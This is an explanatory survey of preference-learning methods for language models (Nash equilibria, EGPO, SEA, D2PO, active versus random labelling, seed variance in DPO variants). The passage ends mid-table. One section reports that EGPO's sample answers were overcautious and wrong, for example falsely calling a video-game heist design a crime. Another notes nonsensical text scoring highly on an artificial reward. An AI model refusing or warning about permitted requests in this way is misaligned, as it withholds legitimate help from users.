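*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) treats preference training as a game. Two players each choose a policy, and each player's payoff is their policy's win rate against the other's. The two payoffs always add up to 100%. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that a game of this kind has a policy with the best possible worst case. Here that worst case is a 50% win rate, because any policy wins half the time against a copy of itself.

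Preference cycles can arise even if every rater is consistent. Suppose three people rank three responses in the orders 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. Two of the three people prefer response 1 to response 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1. A policy that always gives response 1 would lose to response 3 two times in three. The equilibrium policy gives each response a third of the time, and no other policy can beat it on average.

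Most of the methods play a version of the game that charges each player for moving away from the reference policy:

$$V_\beta(\pi,\pi')=W(\pi,\pi')-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

This regularised game has exactly one equilibrium, which *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies with a concept from economics, the quantal response equilibrium. It satisfies

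$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(W(y,\pi^*)/\beta\big),$$

where $W(y,\pi^*)$ is the win rate of response $y$ against the equilibrium policy itself. The formula has the same form as the RLHF solution, with this win rate in place of the reward.

The charge for divergence weakens the 50% guarantee. All that follows from the regularised equilibrium is

$$W(\pi^*,\pi)\;\ge\;\tfrac12-\beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big].$$

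With $\beta=0.1$, the value in the language-model experiment, the equilibrium policy could win only 30% of the time against a rival 2 nats further from the reference policy. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless compared the trained models by plain win rate and did not report their divergences. A method could therefore gain in their comparison by moving further from the reference policy than is optimal in the regularised game.

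The usual measure of distance from equilibrium is the duality gap. For the game without a divergence charge it is

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}W(\pi',\pi)-\min_{\pi''}W(\pi,\pi'')=2\max_{\pi'}W(\pi',\pi)-1.$$

The second form holds because the rival that wins most often against $\pi$ is also the one that $\pi$ beats least often. In the earlier rock-paper-scissors table, a policy that always gives response 1 loses to response 3 90% of the time, so its gap is 0.8. The uniform policy has a gap of zero. In the regularised game, $V_\beta$ replaces $W$. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), which applies the same idea to image generators, describes a well-aligned policy as one that competing policies cannot exploit. The gap measures how far competing policies can exploit a given policy.

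### A trial step and a real step

EGPO works on the policy's logits $\theta$, which are the logarithms of the response probabilities up to a constant. Let $P\pi$ be the list of every response's win rate against policy $\pi$. With step size $\eta$, one update is

$$\theta_{t+1/2}=(1-\eta\beta)\,\theta_t+\eta\beta\,\theta_{\text{ref}}+\eta\,P\pi_t,$$
$$\theta_{t+1}=(1-\eta\beta)\,\theta_t+\eta\beta\,\theta_{\text{ref}}+\eta\,P\pi_{t+1/2}.$$

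EGPO updates the policy with a trial step and then a real step. Both start from the current logits, pull them slightly towards the reference policy, and raise the logits of responses that win often. The trial step measures wins against the current policy, while the real step measures them against the trial policy. The update therefore responds to where the policy was heading, which counteracts its tendency to circle an equilibrium.

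A small calculation with the rock-paper-scissors table shows the effect. It uses a uniform reference policy, $\beta=0.01$ and a step size of 1, which is larger than EGPO's convergence proof covers but convenient for illustration. With only the trial step, a small deviation from the equilibrium grows by about 1.7% per update. With the full EGPO update, it shrinks by about 3.6%. EGPO calculates win rates twice per update, so a fairer comparison replaces the single trial-step update with two of half the size. The deviation still grows, but only by about 0.3% over the two updates.

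A language model has far too many possible responses for anyone to list their logits. Zhou and colleagues therefore use a version of the IPO loss with three responses to each prompt:

$$\left(h_\pi(y,y')-\frac{I(y,y'')-I(y',y'')}{\beta}\right)^{2}.$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are the responses whose probabilities the step changes, $y''$ is the opponent's response, and $I$ is the oracle's verdict. If $y$ beats $y''$ with probability 0.8, $y'$ beats it with probability 0.3, and $\beta=0.1$, the target margin is 5. When $y$ and $y'$ are drawn uniformly from all responses, one gradient step on this loss is equivalent on average to one line of the update above. Many earlier methods define each update as the solution to a separate optimisation problem, which developers approximate in practice with a few gradient steps.

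### How the rival methods differ

The other methods change the source of the responses, the opponent or the type of loss. The query counts in the table are inferred from the losses because the paper gives no totals.

| Method | Source of the responses it trains on | Source of the opponent's response | Oracle queries per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGPO, trial step | Close to uniform | Current policy | 2 |
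| EGPO, real step | Close to uniform | Trial policy | 2 |
| Online IPO 1 | Close to uniform | Current policy | 2 |
| Online IPO 2 | Current policy | Current policy | 1 |
| Nash-MD | Close to uniform | Mixture of current and reference policies | 2 |
| Nash-MD-PG | Current policy | Mixture of current and reference policies | 1 |
| MPO | Current policy | Frozen earlier policy | 1, or 2 with a baseline |

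Online IPO 1 is EGPO without the real step. Its theoretical form is online mirror descent, a standard algorithm for learning in games. The usual guarantee for that algorithm covers only the average of all policies from a run. To use the average, a developer would have to store every policy and pick one at random for each response. However, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* that the last policy also converges if no response's probability moves too far from its reference value. Zhou and colleagues object that nobody has verified this condition. They left Zhang and colleagues' method out of their comparison because they considered it a minor modification of Online IPO 1.

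Online IPO 2 is the online IPO training described earlier, except that the oracle, rather than a proxy, labels the pairs. It needs only one query per prompt, but responses the policy rarely gives hardly ever enter the loss.

Nash-MD changes the opponent to a mixture of the current and reference policies, formed by multiplying a power of one's probabilities by a power of the other's and rescaling the result. Munos and colleagues prove that the last policy's divergence from the regularised equilibrium is at most $8/(\beta^2(T+1))$ after $T$ updates with a shrinking step size. For $\beta=0.1$, the bound reaches 0.1 nats only after about 8,000 updates. With a constant step size $\eta$, the bound from the same proof levels off at $2\eta/\beta$. EGPO's bound falls to zero in proportion to $(1-\eta\beta)^T$ if the win rates are exact.

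Nash-MD-PG is a reinforcement-learning version of Nash-MD. It samples one response from the current policy and one from the mixture, then makes the policy's response more likely if the oracle prefers it, after subtracting a penalty for divergence.

Magnetic preference optimisation (MPO), which Wang, Ma and colleagues proposed in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024), also uses reinforcement learning. The policy plays against a frozen copy of itself, which also serves as the reference. The current policy replaces this copy at fixed intervals, so the constraint to stay close to the original model weakens over time. MPO therefore aims for the equilibrium of the original game, while the other five methods aim for that of the regularised game. MPO performed worse when Wang and colleagues kept the reference fixed for a whole run.

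### Exact tests with ten responses

Before training any language model, Zhou and colleagues ran most of these methods, but not MPO, on preference tables of ten responses, which were small enough to calculate the duality gap. They drew a preference probability for each pair at random between 0 and 1 and also chose the reference policy at random. The algorithms used exact win rates and shared a step size at each value of $\beta$.

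EGPO's gap fell exponentially, as the theory predicts, until it reached the limit of numerical precision. Nash-MD's gap also fell quickly at first but then levelled off at a higher value. Online IPO 2's gap never settled into a steady exponential decline, and Nash-MD-PG converged only when $\beta$ was large. Online IPO 1 nearly matched EGPO at larger values of $\beta$, where a strong tie to the reference policy already damps the circling. EGPO's advantage was greatest at $\beta=0.01$.

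A small $\beta$ keeps the regularised game close to the original but slows convergence. With ten responses and a uniform reference policy, $\beta\approx0.011$ is provably small enough to reduce the gap in the original game to 0.1, so that no rival wins more than 55% of the time. The experiments used a step size of 0.02 at $\beta=0.01$, for which the remaining divergence is guaranteed to fall tenfold every 11,500 updates. At $\beta=0.001$ they used a step size of 0.0002, for which the same guaranteed reduction takes 11.5 million updates.

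These results show that the two-step update works as intended when its assumptions hold. They are weaker evidence of its value for real preferences, because random tables are extremely cyclic. In a random table of ten responses, the chance that one response beats each of the other nine more often than not is $10\times(1/2)^9$, or about 2%. But in the HelpSteer data described earlier, Chen and colleagues found many more strongly transitive tables than cyclic ones, although their tables had only four responses each.

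Another difference is noise in the estimated win rates. If their random errors have variance $\sigma^2$, EGPO's guarantee stops improving at a divergence of $4\sigma^2\log(3N)/\beta$, where $N$ is the number of responses. If each win rate comes from 100 independent yes/no verdicts, $\sigma^2$ is at most 0.0025, so with ten responses and $\beta=0.1$ this divergence is at most 0.34 nats. The proof also requires a step size below about $1/(2N)$. At $\beta=0.1$, the ten-response experiments used a step size twice this bound and still converged, but for free text $N$ is so large that the bound has no practical meaning. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee that EGPO will work on a language model, though it explains why it might.

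### Ten epochs with a language model

For the larger test, Zhou and colleagues made the oracle by fine-tuning Gemma 2 2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, as a classifier on a mixture of public preference datasets. The policy started as another copy of Gemma 2 2B, fine-tuned to follow instructions. The prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset with many questions that invite harmful answers. During training, the policies wrote at most 64 tokens (roughly 50 words) per response. Every method trained only small add-on weights and used the same batch size and learning rate.

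After each epoch, the researchers sampled ten responses to each of 100 test prompts. They matched these with ten responses from the other policy and averaged the oracle's probabilities over the 1,000 pairs. The table gives the win rates against the reference policy.

| Method | Epoch 5 | Epoch 7 | Epoch 10 | Best epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGPO | 76.9% | 75.7% | 75.2% | 77.4% (epoch 8) |
| Nash-MD | 69.8% | 72.1% | 72.9% | 72.9% (epoch 10) |
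| Online IPO 1 | 70.1% | 70.2% | 70.7% | 72.8% (epoch 6) |
| MPO | 58.0% | 71.9% | 66.3% | 71.9% (epoch 7) |
| Online IPO 2 | 64.8% | 63.3% | 65.2% | 66.8% (epoch 6) |
| Nash-MD-PG | 54.3% | 54.6% | 53.1% | 55.2% (epoch 4) |

EGPO's lead over the next-best method shrank from 6.8 points at epoch 5 to 2.3 at epoch 10. EGPO had levelled off by then, while Nash-MD was still improving slowly. The experiment therefore supports the claim that EGPO learns faster more strongly than the claim that it reaches a much better policy.

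MPO's rank depended on when training stopped. It was second after one epoch, fifth after five, third after seven and fourth after ten. Most of its improvement came in a single jump, from 58.5% at epoch 6 to 71.9% at epoch 7. Replacing the frozen opponent and reference could cause such a jump, but the paper does not report when they were replaced.

### Matches between the trained policies

A win rate against the reference policy is a poor substitute for the duality gap, since it reflects play against only one, fairly weak, rival. Munos and colleagues found it misleading in an earlier summarisation experiment judged by a separate language model, PaLM 2 Large. A policy trained only to beat the starting model did so 94.3% of the time but won just 14.8% of its comparisons with an ordinary RLHF policy.

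Zhou and colleagues therefore chose each method's two best checkpoints by win rate against the reference policy and compared them with every other method's two. That gives four results for each pair of methods. The next table shows the range of these results for the three strongest methods and includes the reference policy for comparison.

| Rival | EGPO's win rate | MPO's win rate | Nash-MD's win rate |
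|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 76.9–77.4% | 70.2–71.9% | 72.8–72.9% |
| Nash-MD-PG | 73.6–74.2% | 66.8–68.9% | 70.0–71.2% |
| Online IPO 2 | 64.8–66.2% | 57.2–59.2% | 60.2–61.5% |
| Online IPO 1 | 56.4–57.9% | 52.8–54.8% | 51.9–53.6% |
| Nash-MD | 53.3–56.0% | 50.8–53.6% | – |
| MPO | 50.6–53.1% | – | 46.4–49.2% |
| EGPO | – | 46.9–49.4% | 44.0–46.7% |

EGPO beat every other method. Its closest competitor was MPO, although MPO had done worse than Nash-MD and Online IPO 1 against the reference policy.

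These matches also give a lower bound on each policy's duality gap in the original game, because the best possible rival must do at least as well as the best one tested. EGPO beat one of the Nash-MD checkpoints 56.0% of the time, so that checkpoint's gap is at least 0.12, subject to sampling error. The bound for EGPO is zero because no tested rival beat it. This does not show that EGPO is an equilibrium policy, since none of the rivals had trained against it. The natural next test would be to freeze an EGPO policy and train a new one to beat it.

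### What equal epochs left unequal

The methods may have differed in how many oracle queries and policy updates they made over the ten epochs. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that EGPO "effectively uses two consecutive iterations to update the policy once", which suggests that its trial and real steps each use a new batch of prompts. If so, EGPO made as many queries per epoch as Online IPO 1 and Nash-MD but only half as many full updates. It also made twice as many queries as Online IPO 2 and Nash-MD-PG, whose losses need only one query per prompt.

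If EGPO's two steps instead shared a batch, it made as many full updates as Online IPO 1 but twice as many queries. The extra queries would not explain its lead over Online IPO 1 and Nash-MD, because EGPO had a win rate of 76.9% after five epochs and neither of them exceeded 72.9% in ten. Online IPO 2 may have used only a quarter as many queries per epoch as EGPO, but its best result of 66.8% is below EGPO's 70.3% after two epochs. These early checkpoints only approximate shorter runs, because the learning-rate schedule was set for ten epochs.

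The comparison with MPO is less certain. In their own experiments, Wang and colleagues sampled an extra response per prompt as a baseline and took four gradient steps on each batch. If MPO used two queries per prompt here, it would still be behind EGPO at an equal number of queries. If it used only one, and EGPO's two steps shared each batch, MPO's 71.9% at epoch 7 would have taken fewer queries than EGPO's 70.3% at epoch 2.

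Two methods can make the same number of oracle queries but learn about quite different parts of the preference table. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that each update also determines which responses and opponents the oracle will compare next.

The sampling settings are a larger confound. In theory, EGPO samples uniformly from all responses, but most random strings of tokens are meaningless. As an approximation, EGPO, Online IPO 1 and Nash-MD sampled from the current policy at a temperature of 2, choosing among the ten most likely tokens at each position. The other methods sampled at a temperature of 1. A token that is 100 times as likely as another at a temperature of 1 is only 10 times as likely at a temperature of 2. The three methods that used the higher temperature ranked in the top three at both epoch 5 and epoch 10, so some of their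 advantage may come from more varied training responses. EGPO's lead over Online IPO 1 and Nash-MD is better evidence for the two-step update, because all three used the same settings.

Using the same learning rate for every method does not guarantee a fair comparison either. The shared rate was a tenth of the one Wang and colleagues had used for MPO on the same dataset, which might explain why MPO started so slowly. Nash-MD-PG came last here, yet versions of it were the strongest methods in the summarisation experiment of Munos and colleagues, where they beat the starting model about 98% of the time. The tasks and models were different, but the gap is large enough to doubt that 55% is the best Nash-MD-PG can do.

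Zhou and colleagues also reported the same win rates they had used to choose the checkpoints, which inflates scores for the reason given earlier. Reporting the final checkpoint instead would have lowered MPO's score by 5.6 points and EGPO's by 2.2, and left Nash-MD's unchanged. Win rate against the reference policy is also an odd criterion for methods meant to do well against every opponent. Selecting the checkpoint with the highest minimum win rate across a pool of rivals would suit that goal better.

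With 100 prompts and ten pairs per prompt, the earlier standard-error calculation suggests that the win rates could plausibly be off by about two points. EGPO's margins over MPO, 0.6 to 3.1 points above 50%, could therefore be due to chance. EGPO won all four matches against MPO, but this adds little evidence because the matches used the same prompts and each method's two checkpoints came from the same run. The evidence for EGPO's advantage over Online IPO 1 is stronger. The paper reports only one training run per method, so the variation between random seeds is unknown.

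This is a clean test of optimisation because all six methods had direct access to the preferences that later scored them, so errors in a proxy model could not favour one over another. But the result depends on the preferences of a small classifier. Zhou and colleagues print two sample answers from each policy and praise EGPO's for explaining the harm and offering a safe alternative. When asked how to design escape methods for a video game about robbing a shop, EGPO falsely warns that designing such a game "would be considered as a crime". In the other example, it tells an artist that showing explicit work in public is illegal without a permit, while several rivals correctly reply that the law varies by place. Two examples cannot establish how common such mistakes are, but they show that a policy with a high win rate under this oracle can still give inaccurate and overcautious answers.

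The sample answers are also longer than the 64-token training limit. One of EGPO's has about 80 words. If the scored responses were equally long, the test partly measured how well each policy continues beyond the length of its training responses.

### A reversal that is not a cycle

All the matches fit a single ranking, from strongest to weakest: EGPO, MPO, Nash-MD, Online IPO 1, Online IPO 2, Nash-MD-PG and the reference policy. Zhou and colleagues see evidence of non-transitive preferences because MPO beats Nash-MD directly but has a lower win rate against the reference policy than Nash-MD does. This reversal is not a cycle, because both methods beat the reference policy.

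The reversal does conflict with a stronger condition, that a policy that beats Nash-MD should do at least as well as Nash-MD against any weaker opponent. The shortfall here is 0.9 to 2.7 points, which sampling error could explain. Munos and colleagues found a similar reversal with a clearer head-to-head result. One of their Nash-MD-PG policies beat an RLHF policy 59.8% of the time, but it beat the starting model slightly less often than the RLHF policy did (98.2% versus 99.0%).

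Even a genuine reversal would reveal little about the oracle. Suppose nine responses to a prompt are ranked from 1 (worst) to 9 (best), and the oracle always prefers the better one. A steady policy always gives response 5, an uneven policy gives response 9 60% of the time and response 1 otherwise, and the reference policy always gives response 2. The steady policy always beats the reference policy, while the uneven one beats it only 60% of the time. Yet the uneven policy beats the steady one 60% of the time. MPO's results loosely fit this pattern, since it did worse than Nash-MD against the three weakest opponents and better against the strongest. MPO may simply produce responses of more uneven quality.

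Policies can even form a true cycle under such an oracle. An example from Munos and colleagues, based on a classic puzzle about dice, uses three policies that each choose among three of the nine responses with equal probability:

| Policy | Responses | Beats | Wins out of 9 pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | B | 5 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | C | 5 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | A | 5 |

In the match between A and B, for instance, responses 2 and 4 each beat only response 1, and response 9 beats all three of B's responses, so A wins five of nine comparisons, or 55.6%. The same cycle appears under a Bradley–Terry oracle if the rewards are far enough apart. With five points of reward between neighbouring responses, the better response wins at least 99.3% of the time, which is close enough to certainty to leave the winner of all three matches unchanged.

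The cycle between the policies also doesn't mean that the best policy has to mix its responses. A policy that always gives response 9 beats B and C every time and A 83% of the time, and no policy can beat it. To find out whether their oracle has cyclic preferences, Zhou and colleagues would need to query it about sets of three individual responses to the same prompt and count how often the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first.

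## Methods compared at an equal number of oracle queries

Methods trained for the same ten epochs can use very different numbers of oracle queries, as in the comparison of EGPO with its rivals. The difference matters little when the oracle is a small classifier, but it matters a great deal when people supply the labels. At the prices Dubois and colleagues reported, 1,000 human labels cost about $300, and 50,000 cost about $15,000. In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) retrained their policy from its starting point after each new batch of labels because they assumed that labels cost more than repeated training.

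Some experiments give each method the same number of oracle queries. A method can then do better than the others by choosing more useful pairs for the oracle to judge, or by making better use of each judgement in training.

### Choosing which pairs to label

*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used 50,000 prompts and at most 50,000 oracle queries. The policies were Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters that could already summarise Reddit posts. The oracle was Skywork, a reward model with 8 billion parameters that ranked near the top of a public leaderboard.

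Their method, SEA, estimates the oracle's reward with 20 small neural networks that share a frozen language model. The spread of their predictions shows how much the labels so far have left unsettled. Training repeats these steps:

1. The current policy writes 20 responses to a prompt.
2. SEA picks one of the 20 networks at random and takes the response $y$ that this network scores highest. This is Thompson sampling, a strategy from 1933 that acts on one plausible guess at a time, so that uncertain options sometimes get a trial.
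3. As the opponent, SEA takes the response $b$ for which the networks' predictions vary most:
$$\arg\max_b\ \mathrm{Var}_k\big[\sigma\big(r_k(x,y)-r_k(x,b)\big)\big].$$
4. The oracle labels the pair.
5. Each network trains on five random batches of the oracle's labels so far.
6. The policy trains on the new pairs with the DPO, IPO or SLiC loss.

The variance in step 3 measures uncertainty about the oracle, not uncertainty about the verdict. If every network gives a response a 50% chance of winning, the verdict is hard to predict but the variance is zero. If half the networks give it 10% and half give it 90%, a label will show which half is closer to the truth.

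After the first 1,000 samples, the oracle labels only about 70% of the pairs SEA uses to train the policy. Randomly chosen networks label the rest, and SEA does not train the networks on those pairs.

SEA had a higher win rate than both offline training and ordinary online training, which labels two random samples from the policy. This held at all three model sizes and with all three losses, over three random seeds. With DPO, SEA reached the same win rates as ordinary online training with a fifth to a half as many queries.

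### Win rate during learning and after it

Liu and colleagues measured two win rates. The learning-time win rate is the average over the responses the method submits for comparison. It matters for a public chatbot whose users do the comparing, because they have to read those responses. The final win rate measures the latest policy on held-out prompts, which is what matters to a developer who pays annotators.

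The usual measure of the cost of learning is regret. If $y_t^*$ is the best response to the prompt in round $t$, and the method shows $y_t$ and $y_t'$, the regret under a Bradley–Terry oracle is

$$R_t=r(x_t,y_t^*)-\tfrac12\big(r(x_t,y_t)+r(x_t,y_t')\big).$$

A good learning-time win rate requires a small total regret, whereas a good final policy can follow many rounds of high regret.

Suppose a chatbot has a familiar style of answer that beats a baseline 70% of the time. It could also try ten new styles, nine of which would win 40% of the time and one 80%. If it always uses the familiar style, it scores 70% both during learning and afterwards. If it spreads its queries evenly over the new styles, it averages 44% during learning but can then use the style that wins 80%.

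Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz proved a general form of this trade-off in *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008). To find the best option as reliably as possible, a learner should give every option a fixed share of the trials. To keep total regret low, it should try each inferior option only about $\log n$ times in $n$ rounds, or 11 times in 50,000, ignoring constants. The theorem assumes a short, fixed list of options, so for language models it explains the direction of the effect but not its size.

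The 1-billion-parameter model showed the same trade-off. SEA has a variant for use with the public, which chooses as the opposing response the one that another network scores highest. Liu and colleagues compared this variant with the standard method and with a strategy based on uncertainty alone.

| How the strategy chooses a pair | Learning-time win rate | Final win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two networks' favourites | Highest | Lowest |
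| One favourite and its most uncertain opponent | Middle | Highest |
| The most uncertain pair | Lowest | Middle |

Two top-rated responses are usually both good, which suits users. But the oracle's preference between them provides little information, and the policy updates are smaller because the responses are so similar.

### Using a reward model to stretch the labels

Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) plotted the oracle's average reward against the number of oracle labels used in *D2PO*. Their method trains a reward model, which they call a discriminator, on the oracle's labels and uses it to label many more pairs for training the policy. It keeps updating the discriminator with new oracle labels.

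One task, Word Collector, gives a 50-word response one point for each word it includes from a list of 30. In each round, the discriminator labels 32 pairs of responses, and the policy trains on them with DPO. The oracle then labels the two pairs in which the discriminator scored the responses closest together, and the discriminator trains on those two pairs. The main baseline is online DPO trained only on the oracle's labels.

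D2PO reached a higher reward than the baseline on Word Collector. The paper also reports that D2PO needed only about 100 preferences to reach a reward of about 35 on this task, compared with 300 for the baseline. But the maximum reward on Word Collector is 30, so the result fits Unique Nouns better, a task that counts different nouns and where single responses scored up to 40. These counts also leave out 1,600 labels that both methods used before online training began. Including them, the totals are about 1,700 for D2PO and 1,900 for the baseline, a saving of about a tenth.

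The discriminator helps because it can generalise from a few labels to many new responses. In a small test on Unique Nouns, five new labels raised a reward model's accuracy from 48% to 56.5%, while a discriminator trained with the DPO loss reached only 54% with 50 labels. D2PO had no clear advantage on a fourth task, arithmetic, where each problem has one correct written solution.

A discriminator becomes unreliable if it stops receiving labels. Singhal and colleagues trained one on 50,000 labels and then froze it. As the policy changed, the discriminator's accuracy on the policy's new responses generally fell, sometimes to about 50%, which is no better than chance. Regular new labels prevented this decline.

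Using the policy as its own discriminator was also risky. It failed on Unique Nouns and arithmetic and did poorly on Word Collector, though it worked best on a task that rewards text to which a larger model assigns a higher probability than a smaller one does. The researchers suspect that the policy's labelling errors fed back into its later judgments.

Responses could get high rewards on these artificial tasks without making sense. For example, one Word Collector response that scored 18 points contains the phrase "to ensure the best possible experience to generate the best possible data".

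### Active selection against random selection

Researchers disagree about which pairs are most useful to label. D2PO usually selects pairs with similar scores, although Singhal and colleagues found that random selection generally worked about as well. Active preference learning (APL), proposed by Muldrew and colleagues, instead selects prompts on which the policy's responses vary most, then pairs for which the policy's DPO margin is largest. If the policy confidently prefers the wrong response, the label produces a large correction. With GPT-4 as the oracle and policies of about 1 billion parameters, APL raised win rates by 1–6% on average over random selection.

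That gain was already doubtful for larger models. Liu and colleagues found that APL needed far fewer labels than ordinary online DPO at 1 billion parameters, but that the two performed almost identically at 6.9 billion.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader comparison of APL and random selection. The comparison used online DPO to train Gemma-2B, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The judges were three reward models (DeBERTa, Skywork and Beaver) and three sizes of GPT-5. In each run, the same judge labelled the pairs and scored the policy against its starting model. Both methods had the same labelling budget and 625 training steps.

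The table shows six of the 27 combinations of task, judge and policy, with the mean and standard deviation over three seeds.

| Task | Judge | Policy | Random | APL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1 ± 1.2% | 66.4 ± 1.0% |
| Harmlessness | Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9 ± 19.9% | 75.9 ± 20.2% |
| Helpfulness | Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 92.5 ± 2.7% | 72.0 ± 1.9% |
| Helpfulness | Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 62.3 ± 1.3% | 64.3 ± 2.3% |
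| Instructions | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7 ± 0.1% | 49.0 ± 0.9% |
| Instructions | Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 42.6 ± 22.4% | 61.5 ± 7.0% |

Random selection had the higher mean in 17 of the 27 combinations. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time, so the overall count only shows that APL has no general advantage. The result was clearer with the GPT-5 judges, where random selection won all six comparisons by 3.4 to 18.7 points.

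The largest standard deviations come from settings where some runs collapsed. In one Gemma-2B example with Beaver, all 16 sampled responses were empty after 500 steps, yet the win rate was above 70%. Oh and colleagues suggest that APL makes collapse less likely in fragile models. On harmlessness, Gemma-2B's accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points with random selection and Beaver, but barely changed with APL. Their results on general instructions weaken this claim, because with DeBERTa as the judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points under APL and gained 1.1 under random selection.

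The early gains from APL therefore do not hold in general, at least for online DPO with models of up to 7 billion parameters. *CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) reports an exception on school mathematics problems with checkable answers. After four rounds, a selection rule combining APL's two criteria gave 39.4% accuracy for one base model, compared with 34.6% for random selection.

Oh and colleagues tested only one kind of active selection, so their result does not refute SEA. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report a large gain from a similar approach, which selects the pair on which 100 small reward networks vary most. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, using a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro as the oracle. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method matched offline training on 200,000.

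Only part of that tenfold saving comes from selecting pairs, because the method also learns online. The fairer control is the online method with random pairs, which did better than offline training but worse than the full method. The paper also projects a thousandfold saving, with 1 million labels matching 1 billion offline. This projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest amount of data tested.

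Selecting the most uncertain pairs can work less well than selecting pairs at random. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) selected pairs from the responses of 30 models and trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on them offline with DPO. They measured average benchmark scores rather than oracle win rates. Random selection raised the score by 0.046, and selecting the most uncertain pairs raised it by 0.016. Two rules that selected pairs with a large predicted difference in quality raised it by 0.120 and 0.127.

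A pair that is informative about the oracle may therefore be a poor pair for training the policy. Asghari and colleagues' method partly avoids this conflict by sending uncertain pairs to the oracle but also training the policy on the responses with the highest and lowest estimated rewards. APL also favours large differences, but measures them by the policy's own margin. Tang and colleagues found that their online policies' margins ranked pairs of the policies' own responses no better than chance, which may be why APL gains so little.

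### What equal queries leave unequal

D2PO and its online DPO baseline used the same number of oracle labels on Word Collector, but very different amounts of computation. These counts follow from the paper's settings:

| Quantity during online training | D2PO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle queries | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Responses generated | 128,000 | 8,000 |
| Rounds of reward-model updates | 2,000 | 0 |
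| Pairs used to train the policy, counting repeats | 64,000 | 16,000 |
| Policy optimiser steps | 2,000 | 500 |

The last row assumes 32 pairs per step for both methods. The D2PO column leaves out any extra policy updates on the oracle-labelled pairs.

The baseline would not have been competitive even with as many updates as D2PO. Singhal and colleagues varied the number of updates it made on each batch of labelled pairs. Its reward rose from 12.1 with one update per batch to 16.2 with four, the setting used in the table. With 16 updates, which matches D2PO's 64,000 training pairs, the reward fell to 2.1. D2PO could use more updates because it kept generating new pairs.

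Active selection also adds computation before any oracle query. For 50,000 prompts, SEA generates a million responses, while ordinary online DPO generates 100,000. In Oh and colleagues' experiment, one cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with APL and 9 seconds with random selection. Three extra minutes on one processor may cost little compared with a batch of human labels, but they are not worth it when the labels come from a cheap reward model.

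## Twenty variants of DPO trained with repeated random seeds

The language-model comparison of EGPO with its rivals used one training run per method, so luck may have affected the ranking. Each run depends on a random seed, a number that sets, for example, the order of the training examples. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained plain DPO and 19 variants five times each, with a different seed each time. No variant was significantly better than plain DPO, but scores varied so much between runs that five seeds could reliably detect only differences of nearly eight percentage points or more.

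### A mathematics checker as the judge

Li's judge was a program that compares a model's final answer with the known solution. The main test was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with 1,319 test questions, and the score was the share of correct answers. This score needs no rival policy, but it converts exactly into a win rate. If ties count as half a win, two policies with accuracies $a$ and $a'$ have

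$$W(\pi,\pi')=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(a-a').$$

A lead of four points in accuracy therefore corresponds to a win rate of 52%. The more accurate policy also has the higher win rate against every rival, so the policies' wins cannot form a cycle. The lessons about matched training and repeated seeds apply equally to a preference oracle, but the ranking may not, since a checker doesn't measure most of what people care about in a conversation.

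Li compared eight methods across Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The methods were supervised fine-tuning, four offline preference methods and three versions of GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores several answers to a problem relative to one another. The 20 DPO variants used only the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

All the DPO variants used the same code, preference pairs, optimiser and learning rate, and each trained for three epochs. Li did not tune the variants individually. The pairs came from the model's own attempts at GSM8K's training problems. The stated batch settings work out to about 150 updates per run, so the runs were short.

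The comparison between broader kinds of training was less even. Supervised fine-tuning learned from the dataset's reference solutions, which the preference methods did not use. At 1.5 billion parameters, SGRPO, the best version of GRPO, used 2.8 processor hours per run, while DPO used 0.33.

### The results of the 100 runs

Li compared each variant with DPO using Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by its standard error:

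$$t=\frac{\bar x_1-\bar x_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1+s_2^2/n_2}}.$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two methods' standard deviations across runs, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are their numbers of runs. Unlike the ordinary t-test, Welch's t-test does not assume that both methods have the same variance.

Nineteen comparisons at the usual threshold of p < 0.05 would produce about one false positive on average, even if every variant performed the same as DPO. Li therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/19, or 0.0026. The table shows eight of the 20 methods.

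| Method | Main change to DPO | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | No reference policy; uses odds | 53.9% | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
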